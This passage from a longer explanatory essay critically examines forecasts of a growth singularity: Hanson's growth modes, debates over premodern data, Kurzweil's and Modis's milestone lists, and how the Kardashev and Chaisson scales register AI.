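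Growth would then no longer be limited by the supply of human workers. Factories can produce machines much faster than people can raise and educate workers, and Hanson thinks this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing has also long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a worker would start to fall at that speed. Faster growth would lead to more computers and more spending on improving them, which would make them cheaper still. Unlike an intelligence explosion, this mechanism only requires machines to do most mental work as well as people do, not to design cleverer successors. Hanson expected the machines to be brain emulations, detailed computer models of scanned human brains. AI has instead advanced mainly by training software on data, but the economic argument does not depend on the method.

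Hanson's economic reasoning makes a large acceleration plausible, but the two-week doubling time comes from extrapolating the historical pattern. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he worked out a simple growth model that he calls conservative. World output in that model grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months, according to a passage that a reader quotes on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. That is ten times the normal rate, but at least thirty times slower than the extrapolation. Hanson says that other simple models allow doubling times of a month or a week.

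Finney also challenged Hanson by quoting one of Hanson's own earlier arguments. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson had thought it unlikely that a single new technology could quickly push the economy into very fast growth, because the world takes so long to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer. The labour argument partly answers this objection, because computers so far have mostly needed people to work with them, and a machine that didn't would spread faster. But companies would still need time to build the machines.

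### How much two transitions can support

The estimated doubling time of 9 to 16 days is based on only two past speed-up factors, 246 and 144. If such factors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these two give a 95 per cent range for the next factor of about a half to almost 70,000, or a doubling time of anywhere from twelve years to under an hour. Including the factor of 150 between animal brain growth and hunting narrows the range to between 3 and 57 days. Nearly all the precision therefore comes from treating animal brain size as an earlier stage of the world economy, and Hanson admits that the two are not directly comparable.

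The starting point of 6.3 years is doubtful too. It corresponds to growth of 11.6 per cent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. The fitted curve approaches that rate only in the long run. In 2020, when its industrial term catches up with its farming term, the curve gives growth of 5.7 per cent a year and still rising. In Hanson's own data, growth was between 5 and 6 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s and had dropped to 4 per cent by the late 1990s. His curve has output growing 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, whereas in Roodman's series it only doubled.

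Some of the acceleration in Hanson's data comes from an adjustment. He took most of his series from the economic historian Brad De Long, who multiplied the growth of income per person since 1800 by four to count the benefit of goods that did not exist then. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century with the adjustment, which Hanson used, and 19-fold without it. Even with a similar allowance, growth since 2000 would be below Hanson's curve.

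If industry's true doubling time is about 15 years, the past speed-ups become 246-fold and 61-fold, and the next doubling time is between three weeks and three months. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson starts from 15 years and speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold but gets a week to a month, which fits a starting point of about six years. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) begins with the same three eras and names AI as the best candidate for a fourth. It forecasts growth of 10 per cent or more, with output doubling in years instead of weeks, so forecasts based on the same past modes can differ a hundredfold.

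Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data that stop in 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The CES version, which he prefers and which gives the two-week forecast, forecast only a 22-fold rise because it put the industrial transition at about 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. He concludes that growth rates are easier to estimate than dates, but the two-week forecast is for a growth rate that the economy has not yet reached.

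The formula also does not explain what causes a new growth mode to begin. Roodman points out that, read literally, it implies that the dynamics behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors and took different lengths of time to become measurable. An industrial term that doubles every 6.3 years would have been less than 10⁻⁹⁶ of its 2020 size in the year 1, too small to correspond to any real activity. Hanson suggests that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That is a reasonable explanation of why farming and industry came when they did, but his equations do not include it.

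### The quality of the premodern figures

Hanson's early data combine population guesses with income estimates derived from them. De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed the same relationship held earlier and used it to estimate income from population growth. The output series before 1820 therefore contains no independent evidence about income, and a mistake about population affects both the population and income figures.

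The population figures are poor. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compares six datasets and describes the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. Because compilers reuse one another's numbers, recent tables often contain figures that are 40 to 100 years old. The *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978) is a main source for several later series. Its figure for the time before 10,000 BCE rests partly on the population density of present-day gorillas. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones on their methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." De Long found that nearly all the long-run estimates were close together, but warned that this agreement doesn't show they are correct.

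The hunting mode rests on even less data. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson had two population estimates: 10,000 in 2 million BCE and half a million in about 750,000 BCE. With some 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, they imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years in the first interval and 250,000 in the second. That is consistent with steady exponential growth, but three points can't show what happened between them. Newberry thinks hunter-gatherer numbers almost certainly rose and fell with no sustained growth. He also cites a genetic study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, which found that farming made populations grow five times as fast as they had during earlier hunter-gatherer expansions. If so, hunter-gatherer populations could grow fairly quickly for a while, and their tiny average growth rate reflects repeated setbacks. Genetic evidence can mislead, though, because a group that replaces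 its neighbours can multiply while genetic diversity falls.

Newberry still accepts two broad shifts in population growth, from about zero among hunter-gatherers to about 0.1 per cent a year among farmers, and then to about 1 per cent after the industrial revolution. The ordering is probably reliable, but the ratios that Hanson extrapolates are much less so.

### Continuous acceleration or separate episodes?

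Poor data also weaken the case that growth accelerated continuously. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asked whether the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, as Michael Kremer's model implies. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that growth certainly increased around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

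Garfinkel used population data to estimate b, the feedback exponent that Roodman calls B. Starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later data step by step, he found that b was not clearly above zero until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, b was positive for most of the period, but mainly because of a single data point for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, around the start of farming. He argues that a positive b in the full record proves little, because an economy with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2 per cent afterwards would also produce one, even though its growth sped up only once.

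Garfinkel's test is also consistent with the opposite view. For data up to 1700, the plausible range for b was about −0.2 to 0.5, and Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE was 0.55, just above that range. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had often tested whether b equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and that a 50 per cent error in the population of the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. In the series that De Long used, the population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the doubling time falls from about 1,850 years before the year 1 to 1,130 years after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, the doubling time rises from about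 1,670 years to 2,030, which means that growth slowed.

Garfinkel looked for better evidence in radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists count dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period, since more remains should mean more people, and they correct for the greater likelihood that older material has disappeared. Most of the regional graphs he examined show a short, very large rise, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many of them, numbers then level off or decline. Average growth over the few thousand years around such a rise was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This suggests that growth jumped when farming arrived and did not steadily accelerate afterwards.

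Roodman called this his favourite part of the review and found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. Christiano was not persuaded. The jumps come at different times in different regions, and he had found that separate runs of a single random, continuously accelerating process produce much the same pattern. He also doubted that remains reliably measure population while people are changing how they live and what they make. Garfinkel had relied on published graphs without analysing the data statistically, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that they are almost useless for settling the question.

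Christiano favours continuous acceleration because it needs fewer assumptions. Three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, and they fit badly after 1500, when the data get better and growth rises gradually over centuries. Garfinkel answered that a change from one kind of economy to another need not look like a sum of exponentials. He added that part of the growth after 1500 came from a one-off event, the arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in Europe and Asia.

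Garfinkel himself favours a break at the industrial revolution, mostly because of economic history. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants, through food, fodder or firewood, which limited production and transport. The revolution also began in Britain, when China had about thirty times as many people but, on the usual view, made negligible technical progress. A theory in which more people produce more ideas has trouble explaining this. Christiano replied that a lead of a few centuries is just noise on a scale of ten thousand years, which reconciles the British lead with the long-run trend but doesn't explain why it happened.

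Work on productivity supports a third possibility, that growth has jumped several times but was not exponential between jumps. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount rather than a constant percentage, so its percentage growth gradually falls. For the distant past, his model has productivity rising in a series of straight lines, which become steeper from about 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again found strong evidence for the additive pattern across countries and periods. If these papers are right, history had more than one recent break, and a constant exponential rate describes modern productivity poorly.

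The premodern data can't settle the dispute. Modern data are a problem for both sides, because growth since the 1970s has been too slow to fit either a simple accelerating curve or Hanson's industrial mode.

### Could growth jump again?

Garfinkel thinks that if the growth rate has jumped twice rather than accelerating continuously, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 per cent, though lower than an accelerating curve would suggest. Karnofsky also thinks another jump would remain plausible if history consisted of separate growth modes, but he admits that this would somewhat weaken the argument for explosive growth.

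The estimated chance of another jump in the next century depends on whether one counts opportunities in years or in doublings of output. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few past cases, gives about 0.015 per cent for the next hundred years, based on two jumps in 2 million years. Based on two jumps in the roughly 26 doublings of world output over that period, it gives about 40 per cent for the next five doublings, which would take about a century at the pace of 2000 to 2019. Counting doublings makes more sense if new modes depend on the size of the economy or on the number of things people try, as Hanson supposes, and less sense if the jumps had unrelated causes, but two cases are too few to tell which is true.

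Growth in separate modes can still lead to a singularity. If each mode is about a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next mode and all those after it would together take only slightly longer than the next mode alone. Roodman notes that after a mode with a doubling time of days, another could follow within days and double output in seconds. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the series, probably within a few decades of the next transition.

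A new mode would also be hard to see at first. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before they outnumbered hunters. Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI, imagining an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it makes up 10 per cent of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. At 1 per cent, it adds only about half a point, no more than a typical yearly fluctuation in Hanson's example. Steady world growth is therefore only weak evidence against a coming jump, and the automated sector's growth rate would be a better early sign.

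## Do lists of historic milestones show that change is speeding up?

Lists of milestones can reach back billions of years, while estimates of population and output go back two million at most. The gaps between the events on these lists shrink towards the present, which Kurzweil interprets as a law of acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the rate of change has already peaked. The lists can't show whether change is speeding up, because anyone who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones would produce the same pattern even if the pace of change had been constant.

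### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that progress speeds up through feedback, because the methods developed at one stage of evolution help to create the next. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil applies this argument to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as its continuation.

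Progress with any one method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Kurzweil expects another method to take over each time, as happened in computing, where electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century machines. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

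Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth. The factor of a thousand is ten doublings. The figure of 20,000 comes from applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, whereas continuous growth would give about 15,000. Unlike computing speed per dollar, progress in general has no unit of measurement, so neither figure can be tested until someone defines one.

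In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to what holds information.

| Epoch | What holds the information |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that includes the methods of biology |
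| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

Each of Kurzweil's epochs builds on the one before, as when brains invented technology. The singularity begins in the fifth, where AI matters mainly as one side of a merger between technology and human intelligence. The first four epochs summarise the past reasonably well, but they share no measure that could be projected forward to predict the last two. Kurzweil calls the outcome a destiny, which Fisher and Severini regard as a claim about the purpose of the universe and not just about technology.

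### How the milestone plots work

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration over billions of years is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The gaps range from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

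The slope of the line means each gap is a roughly constant fraction of the event's age. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago comes 500 years before the next, which comes 250 years before the one after that. The gaps add up to a finite time, so the series has a limit date.

Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential. The Russian social scientist Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that it is hyperbolic, and that an exponential curve has no singularity. The two curves differ enormously over long periods. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade since the year 1000, progress would have been 10³⁰ times slower then than in 2000. Kurzweil's ten-year doubling can therefore describe only the recent past, and he does say that the acceleration has been increasing. He doesn't expect progress to become literally infinite.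 Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past.

One of Kurzweil's charts uses 28 "canonical" milestones that Modis had assembled. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) says he gathered 302 events from fifteen timelines, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He sorted the events into time intervals on a logarithmic scale and treated each cluster as one milestone.

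Modis openly acknowledges weaknesses in his data. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the events came from a biology professor's class assignment. Only Sagan's timeline covered the whole period with dates, and specialists had compiled most of the others for their own fields.

The way events are grouped into milestones is a bigger problem. Grouping events over long intervals in ancient times and short ones in recent times helps to produce shrinking gaps between milestones. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion of animal life with the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over more than 200 million years. The transistor and the internet, about 45 years apart on the list, count as separate milestones.

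### Panov's sequence and Korotayev's re-analysis

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. The Australian economist Graeme Snooks had described similar shortening phases, hence the name "Snooks–Panov sequence", but according to Korotayev he did not calculate a limit date. Panov's formula is

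tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ.

Here tₙ is the date of turning point n, T is the time since life began, about 4 billion years, and α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before. Panov found α = 2.67 and a limit date t* of 2004. At that value of α, all the phases after a given one together last 60 per cent as long as it did.

The factor is an average, and individual phases vary widely around it. By Korotayev's dates, one phase is a seventh as long as the one before it, and another is slightly longer than its predecessor. With T at 4 billion years, the formula correctly puts the rise of atmospheric oxygen 1.5 billion years ago, but it puts the start of farming about 30,000 years ago, nearly three times as long ago as it actually happened.

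Korotayev also analysed both lists by dividing 1 by the length of each gap to get a rate of milestones per year, then looking for the limit date that gave the best-fitting curve. In the table, x is the number of years left before the limit, and R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for.

| List | Fitted rate per year | Limit date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as used by Kurzweil | 2.054/x^1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
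| Panov | 1.886/x^1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

On the Modis curve, milestones occur about once every thousand years when 2,000 years remain before the curve reaches infinity, and about once a century when 200 years remain. Korotayev was struck by how closely the two curves agree and by how much they resemble the 1960 population formula, which reaches infinity in late 2026. He admits that the match in dates involves a good deal of coincidence.

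Almost all the evidence for the limit date comes from the last few entries. Moving the limit from 2029 to 2004 shortens the time between the start of farming and the limit by 0.2 per cent, but it shortens the time between 1950 and the limit by about a third. The milestones from billions of years of evolution therefore provide almost no evidence about which decade the limit falls in. Repeating the fit without the final gap in Modis's list, between about 1950 and 1995, moves the limit to about 2003, close to the year 2000, from which Modis counted back the ages of his milestones.

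Korotayev does not expect a singularity, even though his curves contain one. Population growth stopped following a hyperbolic curve several decades before the predicted date, and he thinks the overall pace of change has also begun to slow. He takes the singularity in his curves as a sign of an inflexion point, after which change slows over the long term.

### Would any list show acceleration?

The choice of dates alone can make a list of milestones appear to speed up, whatever the events are. Suppose someone in 2000 lists events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years earlier. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, each a tenth of the one before. If the series continues, the next gaps are 0.9 years, 0.09 years and so on, which add up to one year, so the series reaches its limit in 2000. Someone who chose dates the same way in 1900 would find the same gaps and a limit in 1900.

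People who compile these lists do not choose dates so mechanically, but recording a smaller share of events the older they are has the same effect. If important events had always happened at a constant rate, and an event ten times as old were a tenth as likely to get onto the list, the list would contain about as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. Those events would form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart.

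The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised an early version of this objection in *Postscript Re* (2000), where he asked whether people who saw such trends were playing connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Modis later raised the problem himself. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He concluded that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern.

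A very high R² doesn't answer the objection. Because the gaps in these lists range from billions of years to a few decades, a curve can miss individual gaps by a wide margin and still account for nearly all the variation. Events scattered at random along a logarithmic time axis, with the same range and average spacing as Panov's, would typically give an R² of about 0.97. The fit shows that the gaps shrink roughly in proportion to the events' age, but it can't show whether this pattern comes from history or from the compiler's memory.

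### How defenders reply

Kurzweil's main defence is that the trend doesn't depend on his own choice of events, because he finds the same straight line when he combines fifteen lists. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he also says that adding more points to his graphs makes the trends clearer, and gives the price and performance of computers as an example. That is true for computers because anyone can measure a machine from 1901 and compare it with one from 2001. But adding more milestones would help only if compilers chose old and recent ones in the same way.

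Korotayev offers a better test of independence. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, had no sources in common, and gave only one milestone more or less the same name and date. It is therefore unlikely that one person's taste explains the shape of either list. But both men looked back from about 2000, using records that are sparser for earlier periods. Combining their lists reduces errors that differ between compilers, but not any bias they share.

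The small overlap between the lists has two possible explanations. If each period had many important events, two people could choose different ones and still recover the true rate of change. But if the lists mainly reflect how far back their authors were looking, they would also have similar spacing despite containing different events.

Another defence links the milestones to population. Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold from one of Panov's turning points to the next, while the gaps between them shrank by about the same factor. This fits the idea that more people produce more inventions. But the match is less independent as evidence than it looks, because a population growing hyperbolically doubles whenever the time left before its limit date halves, so any list whose gaps shrink towards the same date will show the match. The comparison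 also covers only the human part of the record, where the early population figures are mostly guesswork.

Comparing lists from different periods would be a better test. Researchers could take the major events from encyclopedias published in 1800, 1900 and 2000 and fit the same curve to each set. The date of a real singularity should be roughly the same in each set, rather than moving with the date of publication as an artefact would. The few existing examples give little support to a fixed date. Henry Adams, writing in 1909, put the end of his phases in 1921, although a variant of his scheme gave 2025. Panov's calculation, first presented in November 2003, put the limit at 2004.

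A quantity that researchers can measure by the same rule in every period would be better still, but it would have to reflect technical progress. IEEE Spectrum's *Singular Simplicity* objects that productivity, a common choice, rose after 1750 partly because markets grew and people divided work more finely.

Fading memory can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. By Modis's dates, life existed on Earth for three billion years before the first multicellular organisms appeared, and nobody thinks historians have forgotten an earlier industrial age. Human technology clearly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. The lists support acceleration in this broad sense, but not a precise curve or a limit date.

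### Is the record the middle of an S-curve?

Modis accepts the milestones but rejects the singularity. He assumes that all milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the amount of change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a short gap must therefore have brought a lot of change. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve of growth along an S-curve, which rises and then falls, to the amount of change per milestone. The bell-shaped curve fitted slightly better, though he calls this a weak argument. The two curves gave very different forecasts.

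| Milestone | Date if change follows an S-curve | Date if change is exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential column speeds up so sharply because change grows by a fixed percentage per milestone, not per year, and the milestones come closer together. By 2022 a new milestone would have arrived every six days, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. That forecast has failed. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis's review of his forecasts twenty years after he first published them, reports that none of the first three milestones on the exponential path has appeared. He thinks the next could come around 2033 as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

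That is only weak support for the S-curve, because Modis again decides what counts as a milestone. Another compiler might already list modern AI as a milestone of the early 2020s. His S-curve also peaks in the mid-1990s, shortly before he published the list, so it may have the same bias towards his own time. He also infers from the curve's symmetry that the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years.

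Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth must eventually level off, but expects this to happen too long after the singularity to matter in practice. Until then, he expects new technologies to replace exhausted ones. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves usually forms part of a larger one, which also levels off. That may be right, but a forecaster can't work out from it how high the larger curve will rise.

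Modis tries to estimate the ceiling from the point where an S-curve separates from an exponential. When an S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent above it, and careful observers can tell them apart. Something that still looks exponential therefore has at least about sevenfold growth ahead. He also argues that a process below about 10 per cent of its final size can't yet affect society seriously, so growth that already has large effects can't have much further to go. In his examples the remaining growth is at most fourteenfold.

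This upper limit was wrong for computer chips. Modis expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level, which was about 3 billion on Intel's largest processors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. The H100 is a different kind of processor, but it shows that manufacturers could fit far more transistors on a chip than he expected.

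Modis's forecast for the internet failed more clearly. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he said the boom was over and use was slowing at 68 per cent of the population in the United States, 45 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent elsewhere. In the 2012 chapter, he wrote that the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent and the European Union would not rise much above 67 per cent. Yet figures from the research firm Forrester, reported in eWeek's *Forrester Finds Half of World's Population Will Be Online by 2017*, already put regular use above 80 per cent in the United States, Britain and Germany. By early 2017, about 90 per cent of Americans were online, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by IP Carrier (2017).

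Modis expected internet use in the rest of the world to level off at 33 per cent within ten years, then grow again once poorer countries had built the infrastructure. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) puts worldwide use at about 6 billion out of 8.3 billion people, or 72 per cent, the level at which he thought Americans would stop. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union is online, use elsewhere is close to 70 per cent. Modis mistook a temporary slowdown for a ceiling, and he may have made the same mistake in claiming that change in general peaked in the 1990s.

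### Kurzweil's AI forecasts in 2026

Kurzweil's 2005 book also made forecasts that people can now check.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer with the computing capacity of a human brain | 2010 | Achieved about a year late |
| The same capacity for $1,000 | About 2020 | Missed by a wide margin |
| A detailed understanding of every region of the brain | About 2025 | Not achieved |
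| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Partly achieved, by a different route |
| Computers that pass the Turing test | End of the 2020s | Achieved for short conversations |
| Nanotechnology devices that can make almost any product | 2020s | No sign of it yet |

The hardware results depend on Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011. In 2020 a $700 graphics card could do about 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, so $1,000 bought less than 1/200 of the capacity he forecast. The gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI systems often use.

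Kurzweil expected scientists to build the software by scanning the brain and working out its principles. AI developers instead trained large neural networks on text and other data, and their systems now match or outperform experts at many kinds of mental work. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. Language models have passed versions that last a few minutes, but Kurzweil had in mind a much higher standard, intelligence indistinguishable from a human's.

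According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that AI will match people at every task by 2029, and he expects the merger of 2045 to multiply human intelligence a billionfold. The 2029 forecast has three years left and looks far more plausible than it did in 2005. If it comes true, it will support his method of extending trends in computing, which he used to derive most of his AI dates. It would do little to confirm the milestone plots, because forecasting when computers will match the brain doesn't require data about the first cells or the invention of writing.

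## What do scales of civilisation measure, and where do they place AI?

Scales of civilisation rank societies by a property such as the power they use or how much of their own design they control. Several use quantities that researchers can measure by the same rule in every period, whereas lists of milestones depend on someone's choice of events. The scales place AI very differently. The best-known one counts only power, and the entire AI industry barely affects a society's position on it. On another, machines that redesign themselves would form the highest stage. The futurist Alvin Toffler's three "waves" (1980) of farming, industry and information put computers at the start of a new era, but he gave no unit for measuring progress within it.

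### Kardashev's scale of power

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev wanted to know how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. He sorted civilisations into three types by their energy consumption. Type I was close to Earth's level at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II could use the whole output of its star, and Type III had energy on the scale of its galaxy. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković, 2016) stresses that Kardashev meant the types as a practical guide to what astronomers might detect, not as a theory of how intelligence develops.

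The American astronomer Carl Sagan proposed finer steps in 1973. He put Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ W and made each further tenth of a type stand for ten times as much power. As a formula, this is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10,

where P is power in watts. The world now uses about 2 × 10¹³ W. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, so K is 7.3/10, or 0.73. The table gives other values. The figure for 1800 comes from *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), and the one for 2025 from Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*.

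| User or source | Power (W) | K |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 1800 | 7 × 10¹¹ | 0.58 |
| Humanity in 1964, by Kardashev's estimate | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 |
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |

Popular accounts often describe Type I as a civilisation that uses all the sunlight falling on its planet, which would take 17 times as much power as Sagan's Type 1.0. The earliest example of this description that Gurses cites is from 1994. By Kardashev's own definition, humanity was already at Type I in 1964.

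A K of 0.73 also makes Type I seem closer than it is, because the scale is logarithmic. Type I needs 500 times the power the world uses now. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, writes that humanity has come roughly three-quarters of the way to Type I, but this is true only of the logarithm of power. At an annual growth rate g, getting there takes log 500 / log(1 + g) years. That is about 314 years at 2 per cent, the average for the industrial era according to *Waste Heat and Habitability*, and about 24 years at 30 per cent. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports growth of 1.7 per cent in 2025, and at that rate it would take almost 370 years. AI could bring Type I within a generation only if it made energy use, and not just economic output, grow explosively.

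Heat is a further obstacle. Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, calculates that releasing an extra 4,800 terawatts (TW) at the Earth's surface would warm it by about 3°C. By the same formula, the 10,000 TW of a Type I civilisation would warm it by almost 6°C. Sunlight collected on the ground mostly avoids this problem because it would have warmed the planet anyway. To reach Type I on nuclear power, a civilisation would probably have to use much of the energy away from Earth.

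### How little of AI an energy scale registers

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the main official estimates of data centres' electricity use. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and projects about 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. Gurses estimates that data centres accounted for 0.7 per cent of the world's energy supply in 2025, counting the fuel burned to generate their electricity. This share includes video streaming, payments and other ordinary computing as well as AI. Closing every data centre would lower K by 0.0003.

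AI could also raise energy use indirectly, by making the economy grow. The IEA estimates that this would add 1 to 4 per cent to world energy demand in 2035, which would raise K by less than 0.002.

AI could have large effects despite these small numbers. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, although newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If a data centre does ten times as much work with the same electricity, K stays the same. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out more generally that a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that uses equal power for sophisticated computation.

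Two recent proposals try to correct this. Sharma multiplies a civilisation's total power by the share that goes to computing and by the number of operations performed per joule. At 10¹² operations per joule, all the world's present energy could support 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second. Sharma assumes a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so this would equal 2 billion brains, though the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Actual machine-learning capacity in 2024 was equal to between 200,000 and a million brains. Giving machine learning 1 per cent of the world's energy would leave K at 0.73 but multiply that capacity by 18 to 110, or by about a third as much after losses in power stations and cooling.

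Gurses adds an efficiency index to K, so that a tenfold cut in the energy per operation counts as much as a tenfold rise in power. The energy a computer needs for one logic operation has fallen by a factor of 10^11.7 since 1950. That gain adds 1.17 units on the combined scale, more than the distance from Type I to Type II, while K rose by only 0.07 between 1964 and 2025. Both proposals reflect the growth of computing much better than Kardashev's scale. But they count operations rather than results, so neither measure would change if an algorithm found the same answer with a tenth of the operations.

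### Chaisson's energy flow per unit of mass

Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard, proposes measuring the complexity of everything from galaxies to computers by their energy rate density, which is the power flowing through a system divided by its mass. Stars and galaxies have at most about 0.01 watts per kilogram, and plants and animals have between 0.1 and 10. The table converts some of his other values to the same unit.

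| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| World society today | 50 |
| Society in developed countries | 200 |
| ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s | 6 |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s | 32 |
| A laptop of the early 2010s | 28 |
| A commercial airliner | 1,000 |
| A military jet | 10,000 |

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 15 watts per kilogram. One of Nvidia's recent racks of AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, which works out to close to 90 watts per kilogram. This places AI hardware above the brain and far below an airliner. Chaisson says the measure concerns complexity and not necessarily intelligence.

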